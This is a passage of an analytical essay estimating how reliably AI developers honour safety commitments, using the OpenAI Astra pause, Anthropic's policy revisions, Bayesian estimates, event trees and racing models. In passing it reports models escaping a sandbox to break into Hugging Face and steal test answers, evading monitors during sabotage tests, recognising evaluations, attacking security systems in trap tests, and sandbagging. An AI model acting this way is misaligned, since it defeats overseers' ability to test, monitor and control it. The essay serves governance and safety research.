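OpenAI also made larger pauses that summer, but the capability trigger did not cause all of them. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is the easiest to misattribute, because OpenAI reported it on August 18 in the same post as the news about Astra but later tied it to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. A modeler who credits that pause to the cybersecurity clause is counting a response to an accident as a response to a threshold.

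The company restarted its large run on August 28 but held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra longer, while it raised their security requirements. On September 1, it declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. By then, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, one of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

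Because OpenAI declared the capability and the safeguards together, it never had a model that was officially Critical and officially unprotected, so on a literal reading the promised halt was never required. The framework also required extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI *forecast* would reach Critical. The company installed such safeguards, which took additional resources, including about 20 percent more computing power for the monitored work.

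OpenAI partly honored its commitment in this case. It could argue that it did so fully, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that it paused workloads that lacked the new safeguards until they complied. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign.

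A stricter judge could code the commitment as evaded, because it called for a halt and smaller-scale work continued. OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient, and its system card reports that Astra could sometimes get past internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. The company was also rewriting the framework during the same weeks and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

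It is hard to tell how much of the response came from the promise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. The company had also just had a very public accident. A trigger that a model reaches when no breach is in the news might draw a smaller response.

### Two disputed triggers at OpenAI

Critics say OpenAI's commitments had come due twice before August. In February 2026, the company rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or works against them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own over long periods, which it believed the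 model could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". The 2025 framework lists the safeguard among the requirements for High cybersecurity capability, where it applies to large-scale internal deployment with no condition about long-range autonomy. The phrase about long-range autonomy appears next to that list, in the description of the risk. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

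The July breach raised the same problem at the Critical level. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nolan reported in *Fortune* that month that several safety experts said this appeared to meet the Critical definition. When asked, OpenAI did not say whether it did. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading but conceded that it left room for dispute. The definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the breach may not have included the most severe kind.

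If the critics are right, both episodes are evasions, but if OpenAI is right, the February safeguards were not due and the July models never reached Critical. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated at that level. Neither case belongs in a first count, because the company never accepted that the promised response was due. But leaving them out altogether would be a mistake, since failing to declare a trigger is one of the main ways to evade a commitment, and an evader will always dispute the case. The solution is to run the estimate both with and without them.

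### A delay that no trigger required

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. But in August, according to Axios, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

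No clause in Anthropic's policy required the November delay, so it isn't a tested commitment and gets no code. It shows that the company will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but counting it as an honored promise would be wrong. Nobody records the occasions when a company could have delayed voluntarily and didn't, so the count would include successes but no failures. A modeler can give discretionary delays their own probability and reserve q for promises.

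A company's voluntary delay is some evidence that it would also delay to keep a commitment, but the company chooses the timing of a voluntary delay. Anthropic picked a length and a date that suited it in November. A commitment's trigger can be met at the worst commercial moment, and the required delay then lasts until the safeguards work.

### The White House commitments

With so few cases, it makes sense to look at how companies treat other voluntary promises. In 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights and report models' capabilities and limitations. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public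 disclosures.

The average score was about 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The rubric measures public evidence, so these scores are not probabilities that a company will honor a commitment. A zero on security may mean that a company has weak security or that it says nothing about its security, possibly for good reasons. The White House commitments also have no trigger. A company could begin meeting them at once, and none of them involved stopping the training of a model.

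The differences between kinds of commitments are a better guide to future conduct than the overall rate at which companies kept them. Companies gave the least evidence of keeping the promise that is both expensive and hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's 2025 amendment also loosened a rule on protecting model weights. A modeler should therefore expect companies to keep commitments about internal security less often than commitments to publish something.

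### Net-zero pledges

Climate researchers have dealt with long-range promises for longer than AI researchers have, and they have a method for assessing them. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues (2023) rated their confidence in 35 national net-zero targets as higher, lower or much lower. The ratings were based on whether each target was legally binding, whether the government had a credible plan for meeting it, and whether existing policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade. About 90 percent of the targets were in the lower two groups.

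The researchers then projected warming several times, counting a different set of pledges each time. The median estimate for 2100 was 2.6°C if countries followed only their existing policies and 1.7°C if every country met its net-zero target in full. The scenarios in between counted only some pledges, depending on their confidence ratings.

The two ends of this range correspond to P_race and P_kept, and the 0.9°C between them corresponds to D, the risk removed. The intermediate scenarios are cruder than the two-outcome formula because each sets q to 1 for pledges above some level of confidence and to 0 for the rest, but they don't require anyone to invent a probability. A modeler can do the same by running a catastrophe estimate with only the legally backed commitments, then with all those that have a detailed plan, and then with every commitment.

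The three criteria also fit the AI cases reasonably well. ASL-3 had a detailed specification, and Anthropic had started work on it before any model needed it. The later levels that its promise to pause depended on were largely undefined, and some of the security they implied was impossible at the time. OpenAI specified no safeguards when it wrote its Critical clause, but by August 2026 California law required it to comply with its own framework. OpenAI's response fell somewhere between the other two. Three cases chosen after the fact can't validate a scoring system, but they justify giving a higher q to a commitment whose safeguards already exist on paper and partly in practice.

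The comparison is limited by differences in competition and timescale. A ton of carbon that one country doesn't emit stays out of the air whatever other countries do, at least to a first approximation, but a developer's pause may lose most of its value if another developer catches up. Most net-zero dates are also decades away, so the confidence ratings are expert judgments that can't yet be checked against outcomes.

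### From three cases to a probability

In three episodes, the company itself accepted that a trigger was reached or near and that the commitment applied. The company honored the commitment in one (ASL-3), revised it in another (Anthropic's promise to pause) and partly honored it in the third (Astra).

The obvious estimate of q is one third, but a proportion from three cases says nothing about its own uncertainty. A better approach starts with a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing any cases, every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If companies then honor k of n tested commitments, q follows a beta distribution:

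q ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), with mean (1 + k) / (2 + n)

With k = 1 and n = 3, this is Beta(2, 3), and the mean is 2/5, or 0.40. The probability that q lies below some value x is

1 − (1 − x)⁴ − 4x(1 − x)³

Setting this to 0.05 and 0.95 gives a 90 percent interval for q of about 0.10 to 0.75. There is still a 31 percent chance that q is above one half. In the invented two-year example, where P_race is 23 percent and P_kept is 8 percent, the catastrophe risk is about 22 percent if q is 0.10 and about 12 percent if q is 0.75.

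The codes are open to dispute, and with three cases each dispute has a large effect.

| Coding | Honored | Distribution | Mean q | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 of 3 | Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.75 |
| ASL-3 only partly honored, because of the amendment | 0 of 3 | Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| Astra fully honored | 2 of 3 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
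| Promise to pause left out as never tested | 1 of 2 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| February and July disputes at OpenAI added as evasions | 1 of 5 | Beta(2, 5) | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.58 |

The choice of prior affects the estimate about as much as the coding does. A forecaster who began with strong trust in the companies, say a Beta(9, 1) prior with a mean of 0.90, would still estimate 0.77 after seeing one commitment honored out of three. The White House scores do little to settle which prior is right. Using 53 percent as the prior mean moves the estimate from 0.40 to 0.41 if the prior has the weight of two observations, and to 0.48 if it has the weight of ten. Ten is probably too much weight, since the scores measure something different from q.

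### Two companies, shared pressures

The three cases are not independent draws, although the beta calculation assumes they are. Two of them are decisions by Anthropic, made by much the same leadership. The company's experience with ASL-3 also influenced the rewrite, because working with the thresholds showed it how ambiguous they were.

OpenAI and Anthropic also affect each other. Both were heading toward stock market listings in the summer of 2026, and the press compared their decisions week by week. Axios's headline on the August pauses was about one company blinking first. Pressures that make one company reluctant to stop, such as a rival about to release a stronger model, probably affect the other at the same time.

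Statisticians handle clustered data by shrinking the sample. If any two cases have a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the three cases are worth 1.5. Keeping the same proportion of successes gives Beta(1.5, 2), with a mean of 0.43 and a 90 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.83. The mean barely moves, and the interval now takes in almost anything a reasonable person might have guessed before looking.

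Shared uncertainty also affects forecasts. Suppose two future commitments have the same unknown probability q of being kept, distributed as Beta(2, 3). The chance that both fail is 0.40, compared with 0.36 for two independent commitments that each have a 0.40 chance of being kept. The gap widens with more commitments. A simulation should draw q once per run for a group of similar commitments, for the same reason that it should draw an uncertain trigger only once.

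None of the three cases involves Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so applying 0.40 to them assumes that they resemble Anthropic and OpenAI. The interval for them should be even wider.

### Promises that change before they fall due

Counting broken promises makes companies look more reliable than they are, because companies can change a promise before it comes due. Suppose companies make ten commitments, six easy to keep and four burdensome. They keep the six easy ones but rewrite their policies as the triggers for the other four approach, so those four never bind. The companies kept all six commitments that came due, but only 60 percent of the original ten produced the promised response. If the four burdensome commitments would have removed most of the risk, even the 60 percent figure overstates how much of the promised risk reduction the companies delivered.

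The commitments that are hardest to keep leave the sample first, which is called informative censoring in survival analysis. Standard methods don't account for this because they assume that cases that leave early resemble those that stay.

The formula can include this directly. Let v be the chance that a company revises a commitment away before its trigger, and h the chance that it honors a commitment that is still in force. The chance that a promise made today will produce its response is

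(1 − v) × h

With invented values of 0.4 and 0.8, that is 0.48, although anyone studying only the promises that fell due would observe 0.8.

Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer in 2024. In its 2025 rewrite, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with long-range autonomy, to a group of "research categories" with weaker requirements. Ten months later, it cited long-range autonomy to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex needed no extra safeguards. None of these changes counts as a broken promise or appears in the three-case sample, because the companies had not reported that any of the triggers was near.

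Not every revision should count as a failure. Some revisions tighten a policy, as when OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category in 2025. Others drop a promise for reasons unrelated to how hard it would be to keep. The safest practice is to track each commitment from the day the company publishes it and to record every later change, along with how close the company was to the trigger at the time.

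OpenAI's old promise to halt was tested only because Astra reached the Critical threshold before the company had made its expected update to the Critical rules. If OpenAI had finished that update in July, there might have been no case to code as kept or broken.

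## Separating honored, revised and evaded commitments in the model

The honoring probability q combines different failures. A company can rewrite a promise a year before it matters, fail to notice that a model has reached the trigger, deliver half of the response, or drop the safeguards after two months. Replacing q with four questions, each asked only if the answer to the previous one was yes, separates these cases.

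1. Is the commitment still in force when a model reaches the trigger?
2. Does the developer declare that the model has reached it?
3. Does the developer make the promised response in full?
4. Does the developer keep the response up until the exit condition holds?

If q₁ to q₄ are the chances of a yes at each step, then

q = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄

Engineers call a branching structure like this an event tree. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend adapting event trees to AI and warn that published risk estimates tend to overlook how the steps depend on one another.

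### A worked example

Revision can happen in any month, so a modeler can treat it like a hazard. If m is the monthly revision rate, the chance that a commitment survives T months is

q₁ = exp(−mT)

Suppose m is 0.02 and a model will reach the trigger in 18 months. Then q₁ = exp(−0.36), or 0.70. Suppose also that the chance that the developer declares the trigger is 0.8, that it responds in full is 0.7, and that it maintains the response is 0.8. These figures are invented.

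| Question (invented figures) | Chance of yes | Chance of reaching this point | Failure at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in force after 18 months? | 0.70 | 0.70 | Revised: 0.30 |
| Trigger declared? | 0.80 | 0.56 | Not declared: 0.14 |
| Response made in full? | 0.70 | 0.39 | Made only in part: 0.17 |
| Kept up until the exit condition holds? | 0.80 | 0.31 | Abandoned early: 0.08 |

The developer has a 0.31 chance (q) of honoring the commitment, even though each step is more likely to succeed than to fail. Ruling out revision alone would raise q to 0.45, as would guaranteeing a full response alone. Guaranteeing the declaration alone would raise it only to 0.39.

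Each chance has to be conditional on the earlier answers. Suppose half of all developers are resolute, with chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 at the last three steps, and half are reluctant, with chances of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. The averages are the 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 of the example. But developers that declare a trigger are disproportionately the resolute ones, so the chance of a full response *among those that declare* is 0.74, and the chance that those responding in full keep it up is 0.87. With the correct conditional figures, q is 0.36 instead of 0.31. (The two types of developer are invented too.)

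### The revision rate

The record supports only a rough value for m. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. OpenAI has had a rule against developing its most dangerous category of model, in one form or another, for about 36 months. One withdrawal in these 65 months combined gives a rate of 0.015 a month. Because this rests on a single event, the 90 percent interval runs from just under 0.001 to about 0.07, and a commitment's chance of surviving 18 months ranges from 27 to 99 percent.

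*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses a larger sample, tracing individual commitments across the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent were weakened, removed or moved to another document. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite weakened, removed or moved 30 of 41 commitments over 16 months, and Anthropic's 2024 rewrite did the same to 47 of 73 over 13 months. Both work out to about 8 percent of the remaining commitments each month.

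That is too high for m, because Zhu's count includes changes that narrow a commitment without removing its main effect. The invented rate of 0.02 would be right if a little over a third of the weakenings Zhu counted had removed the commitment's main effect.

The rate probably rises as the trigger gets closer. A promise about a distant capability is easy to leave on paper, but once the capability is a year or two away, managers have to find the money, staff and time to fulfill it. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, described this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing its next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much.

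A company in that position also has a reason to revise early. Karnofsky argued that a last-minute change would send a worse signal to other developers than a principled revision made sooner. Revisions may therefore cluster some months before a trigger. Zhu's figures fit a rising rate. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite weakened 56 of 69 commitments in nine months, or about 18 percent a month, which is more than double the company's earlier rate, although these figures cover only one company and two periods. Pressure from rivals also raises m, and the model can include it as a multiplier on the monthly rate.

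To let the rate vary, replace mT with the sum of the monthly rates:

q₁ = exp(−(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T))

In an invented example, the rate is 0.01 a month until six months before the trigger, then 0.04. Over 18 months the rates add up to 0.36, so q₁ is 0.70, the same as with a constant rate of 0.02. If a model reaches the trigger after only six months, q₁ is 0.89 with the constant rate and 0.79 with the rising one. If rates do rise this way, assuming a constant rate overstates q₁ for promises with nearby triggers.

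A smooth version sets the rate to m₀ × exp(bx), where x runs from 0 today to 1 at the trigger and b sets how steeply the rate climbs. The sum is then about m₀T(exp(b) − 1)/b. If m₀ is 0.01 and the rate quadruples by the trigger (b = 1.39), the sum over 18 months is 0.39 and q₁ is 0.68.

### Why a trigger can go undeclared

A company can avoid reaching a trigger by changing it. GovAI noted that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped a lower threshold for automated research, which a model met if it could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model no longer triggers a commitment by reaching that level, so the change belongs in the revision branch.

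Other edits keep the trigger but make it vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as its example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. A later version mentions only "historical rates", though Zhu points out that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". A vaguer trigger makes it easier to argue that a given model falls below it. The modeler should record such an edit as a lower q₂ and leave it out of m to avoid counting it twice.

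Tests can also underestimate a model, because drawing out its full ability (elicitation) takes good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of up to 12 leading models on seven difficult benchmarks with different limits on how much text each model could generate. Larger limits raised scores substantially in several domains, including cybersecurity, and newer models reached higher scores at large limits. A test with a fixed limit can therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an online critique, accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of eliciting too little of their models' ability and of publishing too little for outsiders to judge the size of the error.

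Weak elicitation often delays a declaration without preventing it. To use invented figures, if a test underestimates capability by five points and capability grows by two points a month, the developer declares two and a half months late. That delay belongs in the lag between trigger and response. The "not declared" branch is for models that the developer never declares, or declares too late for the response to matter.

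Models can also recognize a test and behave differently in it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web research benchmark it was taking and used the same research skills to get around it. A model that deliberately hid a dangerous skill would be a more serious problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose and another team try to tell them apart from harmless ones. The second team could not do so reliably, although a little training on the test task restored the hidden ability. The models underperformed because they were trained to, not because they chose to, so the result is evidence about the limits of evaluators.

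A model's awareness of a test does not by itself justify a low q₂. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and changing behavior because of it. The study covered openly available models, and its evidence on behavior came mostly from a single model.

The wording of the trigger decides what happens when test results are ambiguous. Suppose that when a model has in fact reached the trigger, the tests show this clearly 40 percent of the time, are ambiguous 50 percent of the time and wrongly clear the model 10 percent of the time. If the commitment applies whenever the developer "cannot rule out" the capability, an ambiguous result is enough, and q₂ is 0.9. If it applies only when the developer determines that the model has the capability, and the developer does so in a quarter of ambiguous cases, q₂ is about 0.53. (These figures are invented.)

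Ambiguity about the level of risk may be the normal case. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot show that it is high either, and Anthropic was in that zone after its biology tests.

In that zone, the developer's incentives matter more. Karnofsky wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding otherwise would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. He was arguing for the rewrite, but he was also making an admission about his own employer, and GovAI lists the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the change. The more a developer would lose by carrying out the promised response, the lower q₂ should be.

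### Partial and abandoned responses

After declaring a trigger, a developer can still fall short by judging weak safeguards to be sufficient. The company usually makes this judgment itself, as it did for Astra, and outsiders see only part of the evidence. OpenAI published a summary of its internal safeguards report and withheld details that might help attackers.

These judgments matter more than they used to. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from saying their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities to saying the models might have them but safeguards prevent misuse. This change raises q₂ and shifts more of the risk of failure to q₃.

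Models that recognize tests are a problem here too. In one of OpenAI's tests, which used traps that invited a model to attack surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may be better at spotting traps. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, favors the second explanation and points out that Astra remarked on being tested in 9.6 percent of another set of transcripts, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Neither result shows which explanation is right. A modeler who treats such a test as evidence of good safeguards should assign some probability to the possibility that it measured the model's ability to recognize tests instead.

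A response can also cover use by customers but not by the company's own staff, as a hold on public release does. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use. According to GovAI, Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company decides that it could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Before setting q₃, the modeler has to check which uses the promised response covers, or a limit on release will be counted as a full response.

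*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that the expense of pausing gives developers strong incentives to comply only superficially. Karnofsky makes the related point that staff who think a safeguard is unreasonable may follow its letter but neglect its purpose.

The fourth question is whether the response lasts, which depends on upkeep. Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests sometimes block legitimate work. Customers ask for exemptions, and partners that offer the models on other platforms have to run the same filters. Karnofsky reports that publishing a description of the safeguards helped maintain them, because colleagues often objected to proposed changes by pointing out that the company would have to explain them in the next update.

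If the response has to last for an uncertain time, a monthly failure rate works better than a fixed q₄. For example, if the response has a 0.8 chance of lasting six months (an invented period), the failure rate is about 0.037 a month, and the chance of lasting twelve months at that rate is 0.64.

Partial and abandoned responses still remove some risk, so the modeler should give each its own response size. If both were half the size of a full response, another invented figure, the average response in the example would be 0.44 of what was promised, compared with 0.31 if only full compliance counted.

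### Visible and hidden failures

The model needs separate branches for revision and evasion because they affect others differently. When a company openly withdraws a promise, legislators can write a rule to replace it, rivals can reconsider their own plans, and employees can object or leave. If the company instead leaves the promise on its website but doesn't act on it, they keep relying on it.

The contrast is weaker in practice because many revisions are hard to see. Zhu found that for 64 percent of material changes, a reader could not learn from the company's own account what had changed and in which direction. That figure counts accounts that named only the general class of change as failures, and it drops to 30 percent if they are not counted. On the stricter measure, readers could not identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings.

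The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu was the only human coder, and the language models that checked the coding often disagreed about which changes a company had announced. Still, companies left weakenings unidentified more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions for which they had published an account. Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of those replacements materially changed commitments.

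If the 70 percent figure held for the revised branch in the example, 0.21 of its 0.30 would be revisions made without a clear announcement. That is probably too high for the commitments that matter most, because outsiders noticed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Seeing a revision doesn't give outsiders power over it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic loosened its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose a penalty. California now requires a justification. But Zhu found that unidentified changes were at least as common after that law took effect (67 percent) as before (60 percent), though the comparison covered only eight revisions. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

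Even a visible failure may draw little response. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets and 320 stopped reporting on them. The press covered three of the misses and none of the cases where reporting stopped. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental scores, whereas setting a new target earned companies favorable attention. If AI companies are treated similarly, they face no penalty for letting a promise lapse quietly and little for failing openly.

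### Whether a promise likely to fail is worse than none

Some critics go further and argue that a promise likely to fail does more harm than having no promise, because it reassures people who would otherwise have acted. The four-stage chain makes this claim testable. Let w be the chance of a hidden failure, and L the extra catastrophe risk that results because others relied on the promise. The commitment does net harm if

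w × L > q × D

where D is, as before, the risk removed by a kept promise. In the example, the three failures that can occur after a model reaches the trigger add up to 0.39. Treating all of them as hidden is the assumption least favorable to the commitment. With the invented D of 15 percentage points, the right-hand side is 0.31 × 15, or about 4.7 points, so L would have to exceed 12 points. Misplaced trust would have to add about four-fifths as much risk as a kept promise removes. If the quietly revised 0.21 also counts as hidden, the break-even point falls to about 8 points.

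A much weaker promise, with an invented q of 0.05 and a w of 0.65, does net harm once L is above about 1.2 points. A low q alone doesn't make a promise harmful on net, because w could be low too. A promise that a developer would almost certainly withdraw openly does little good, but it also falsely reassures few people.

The best evidence on L comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials in the United States. Modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. AI safety frameworks come close to that condition, since most leading developers have one. The effect does not depend on companies breaking their promises, so even a commitment they keep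 might lead to weaker law.

Exposing a hollow promise may not undo its effect. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) surveyed 2,112 Swiss voters. Some read about voluntary measures by retailers or car importers, others read the same text followed by an accusation that the measures were for show, and a placebo group read about neither. The accusation lowered people's opinion of self-regulation but only modestly raised their support for government rules. A modeler should therefore allow for some harm from reliance on the original promise, even when a company revises it openly.

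The California, New York and EU AI laws grew out of voluntary frameworks, so the promises helped produce regulation, though they may also have discouraged it. But those laws mostly hold companies to frameworks the companies designed themselves, and Karnofsky concedes that nobody has come close to passing a rule that requires ambitious safeguards or a pause. We would expect this pattern if voluntary promises encourage mild regulation and displace strict regulation, but a political climate hostile to strict rules would produce it too, even if the promises gave no false reassurance.

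People did rely on Anthropic's promise. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader recalled that company employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and had urged the reader to hold Anthropic to it. GovAI also thought that the company had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. L would be large if people had dropped plans for regulation because of the promise, but neither account shows that anyone did.

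Karnofsky objects to promises that a company can't keep mainly because he thinks they distort its risk assessments and lead staff to work on safeguards they have no chance of finishing. But he also believes that the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. That benefit didn't depend on whether the company would ever have paused, so it belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality as a separate term. GovAI adds that the promise to pause made it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards, though GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

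The argument for dropping such promises depends on q being close to zero. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading AI company would, on its own, pause or slow development significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra six months later makes a q of zero hard to defend, though it doesn't refute him.

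## Making the chance of honoring depend on competition

Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would pause alone, and the usual reason for that doubt is competition. A company that pauses reduces a risk everyone shares, but it alone falls behind its rivals. A fixed q can't capture how this incentive changes when a rival catches up or an outside inspector arrives. To make q depend on competition, a modeler can start from the choice a company faces when its model reaches the trigger.

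### The choice at the trigger

Suppose a company will be worth V_kept if it makes the promised response and V_race if it doesn't, as long as no catastrophe happens. After a catastrophe it is worth nothing. A company that cares only about its own value honors the promise if

(1 − P_kept) × V_kept ≥ (1 − P_race) × V_race

Since 1 − P is exp(−H), taking logarithms gives a simpler condition:

H_race − H_kept ≥ ln(V_race / V_kept)

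The left side is the cumulative hazard that the response removes. The right side is roughly the share of its value that the company gives up, if that share is small. In the invented two-year example, the left side is 0.264 − 0.084 = 0.18, so the company would accept losing up to about 16 percent of its value.

The chance that a company honors its commitment depends on how much hazard its leaders believe the response removes, which may be far from the true amount. A pause removes less hazard if a rival builds the same model a few months later.

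The lead comes in on the other side. Suppose the promise is a six-month pause and rivals carry on. A company that starts two months ahead ends up four months behind. Let M be the number of months it ends up behind, u the share of its value that each of those months costs, and B the cut in cumulative hazard that its leaders expect. The company honors the promise if B is larger than u × M. A modeler can't see B or u exactly, so a smooth curve is more sensible than a yes or no:

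q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(B − u × M) / 0.05))

The 0.05 reflects the modeler's uncertainty, and a larger value would flatten the curve. With invented values of 3 percent for u and 0.09 for B (half of 0.18, because rivals continue), q falls quickly as the lead shrinks.

| Lead before a six-month pause (invented figures) | Months behind afterward | q |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0.86 |
| 4 months | 2 | 0.65 |
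| 3 months | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 months | 4 | 0.35 |
| 1 month | 5 | 0.23 |
| None | 6 | 0.14 |

Real leads are in the lower half of this table. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The table assumes that rivals keep going regardless of what the company does. If they would slow down in return, pausing would hurt the company less, and its best choice would depend on what it expects them to do.

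### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without any government telling them to. Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g between zero and one. (This g is the speed of safety, not the growth in capability that g stood for earlier.)

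The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's capability. It is zero while that capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard may jump, and it may then keep rising as capability moves further past the threshold. It is a state hazard, so a firm that pauses above the threshold is still exposed until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

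Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. This distance can be zero (the leader slows at once) or infinite (it never slows). Once the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up if they are a little above it, then advance together at speed g.

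Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing one. (If the hazard jumps at the threshold and then stays flat, the effective hazard is just the size of the jump.) There are three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing.
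- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that two level firms give up by slowing together. Their profits grow at α − β if both race, but only at g(α − β) if both keep pace with safety. If the hazard they avoid by slowing is smaller than this difference, each does better by racing.

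The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows alone gives up more. Its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows, so it loses the full return α on the progress it forgoes. Slowing against a rival that never slows is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. If we assume for scale that the unit is a year, these are hazards of about 4 and 8 percent a month. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region. If the rival always races, a leader that slows down until the rival draws level and then races again earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. If the rival paces once the two are level, slowing down earns the leader more. The same technology and profits can therefore support either racing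 or slowing down.

In the lowest region, a promise to slow down goes against the firm's interest, so without a penalty q should be near zero. In the highest region, the firm would slow down anyway, so q is near one but the promise adds little safety. In the middle region, a public promise can make slowing more likely, because it may persuade the rival that the firm is willing to slow down. Each firm there slows only if it expects the other to, so their choices are nearly a single event, and a simulation should usually sample them jointly.

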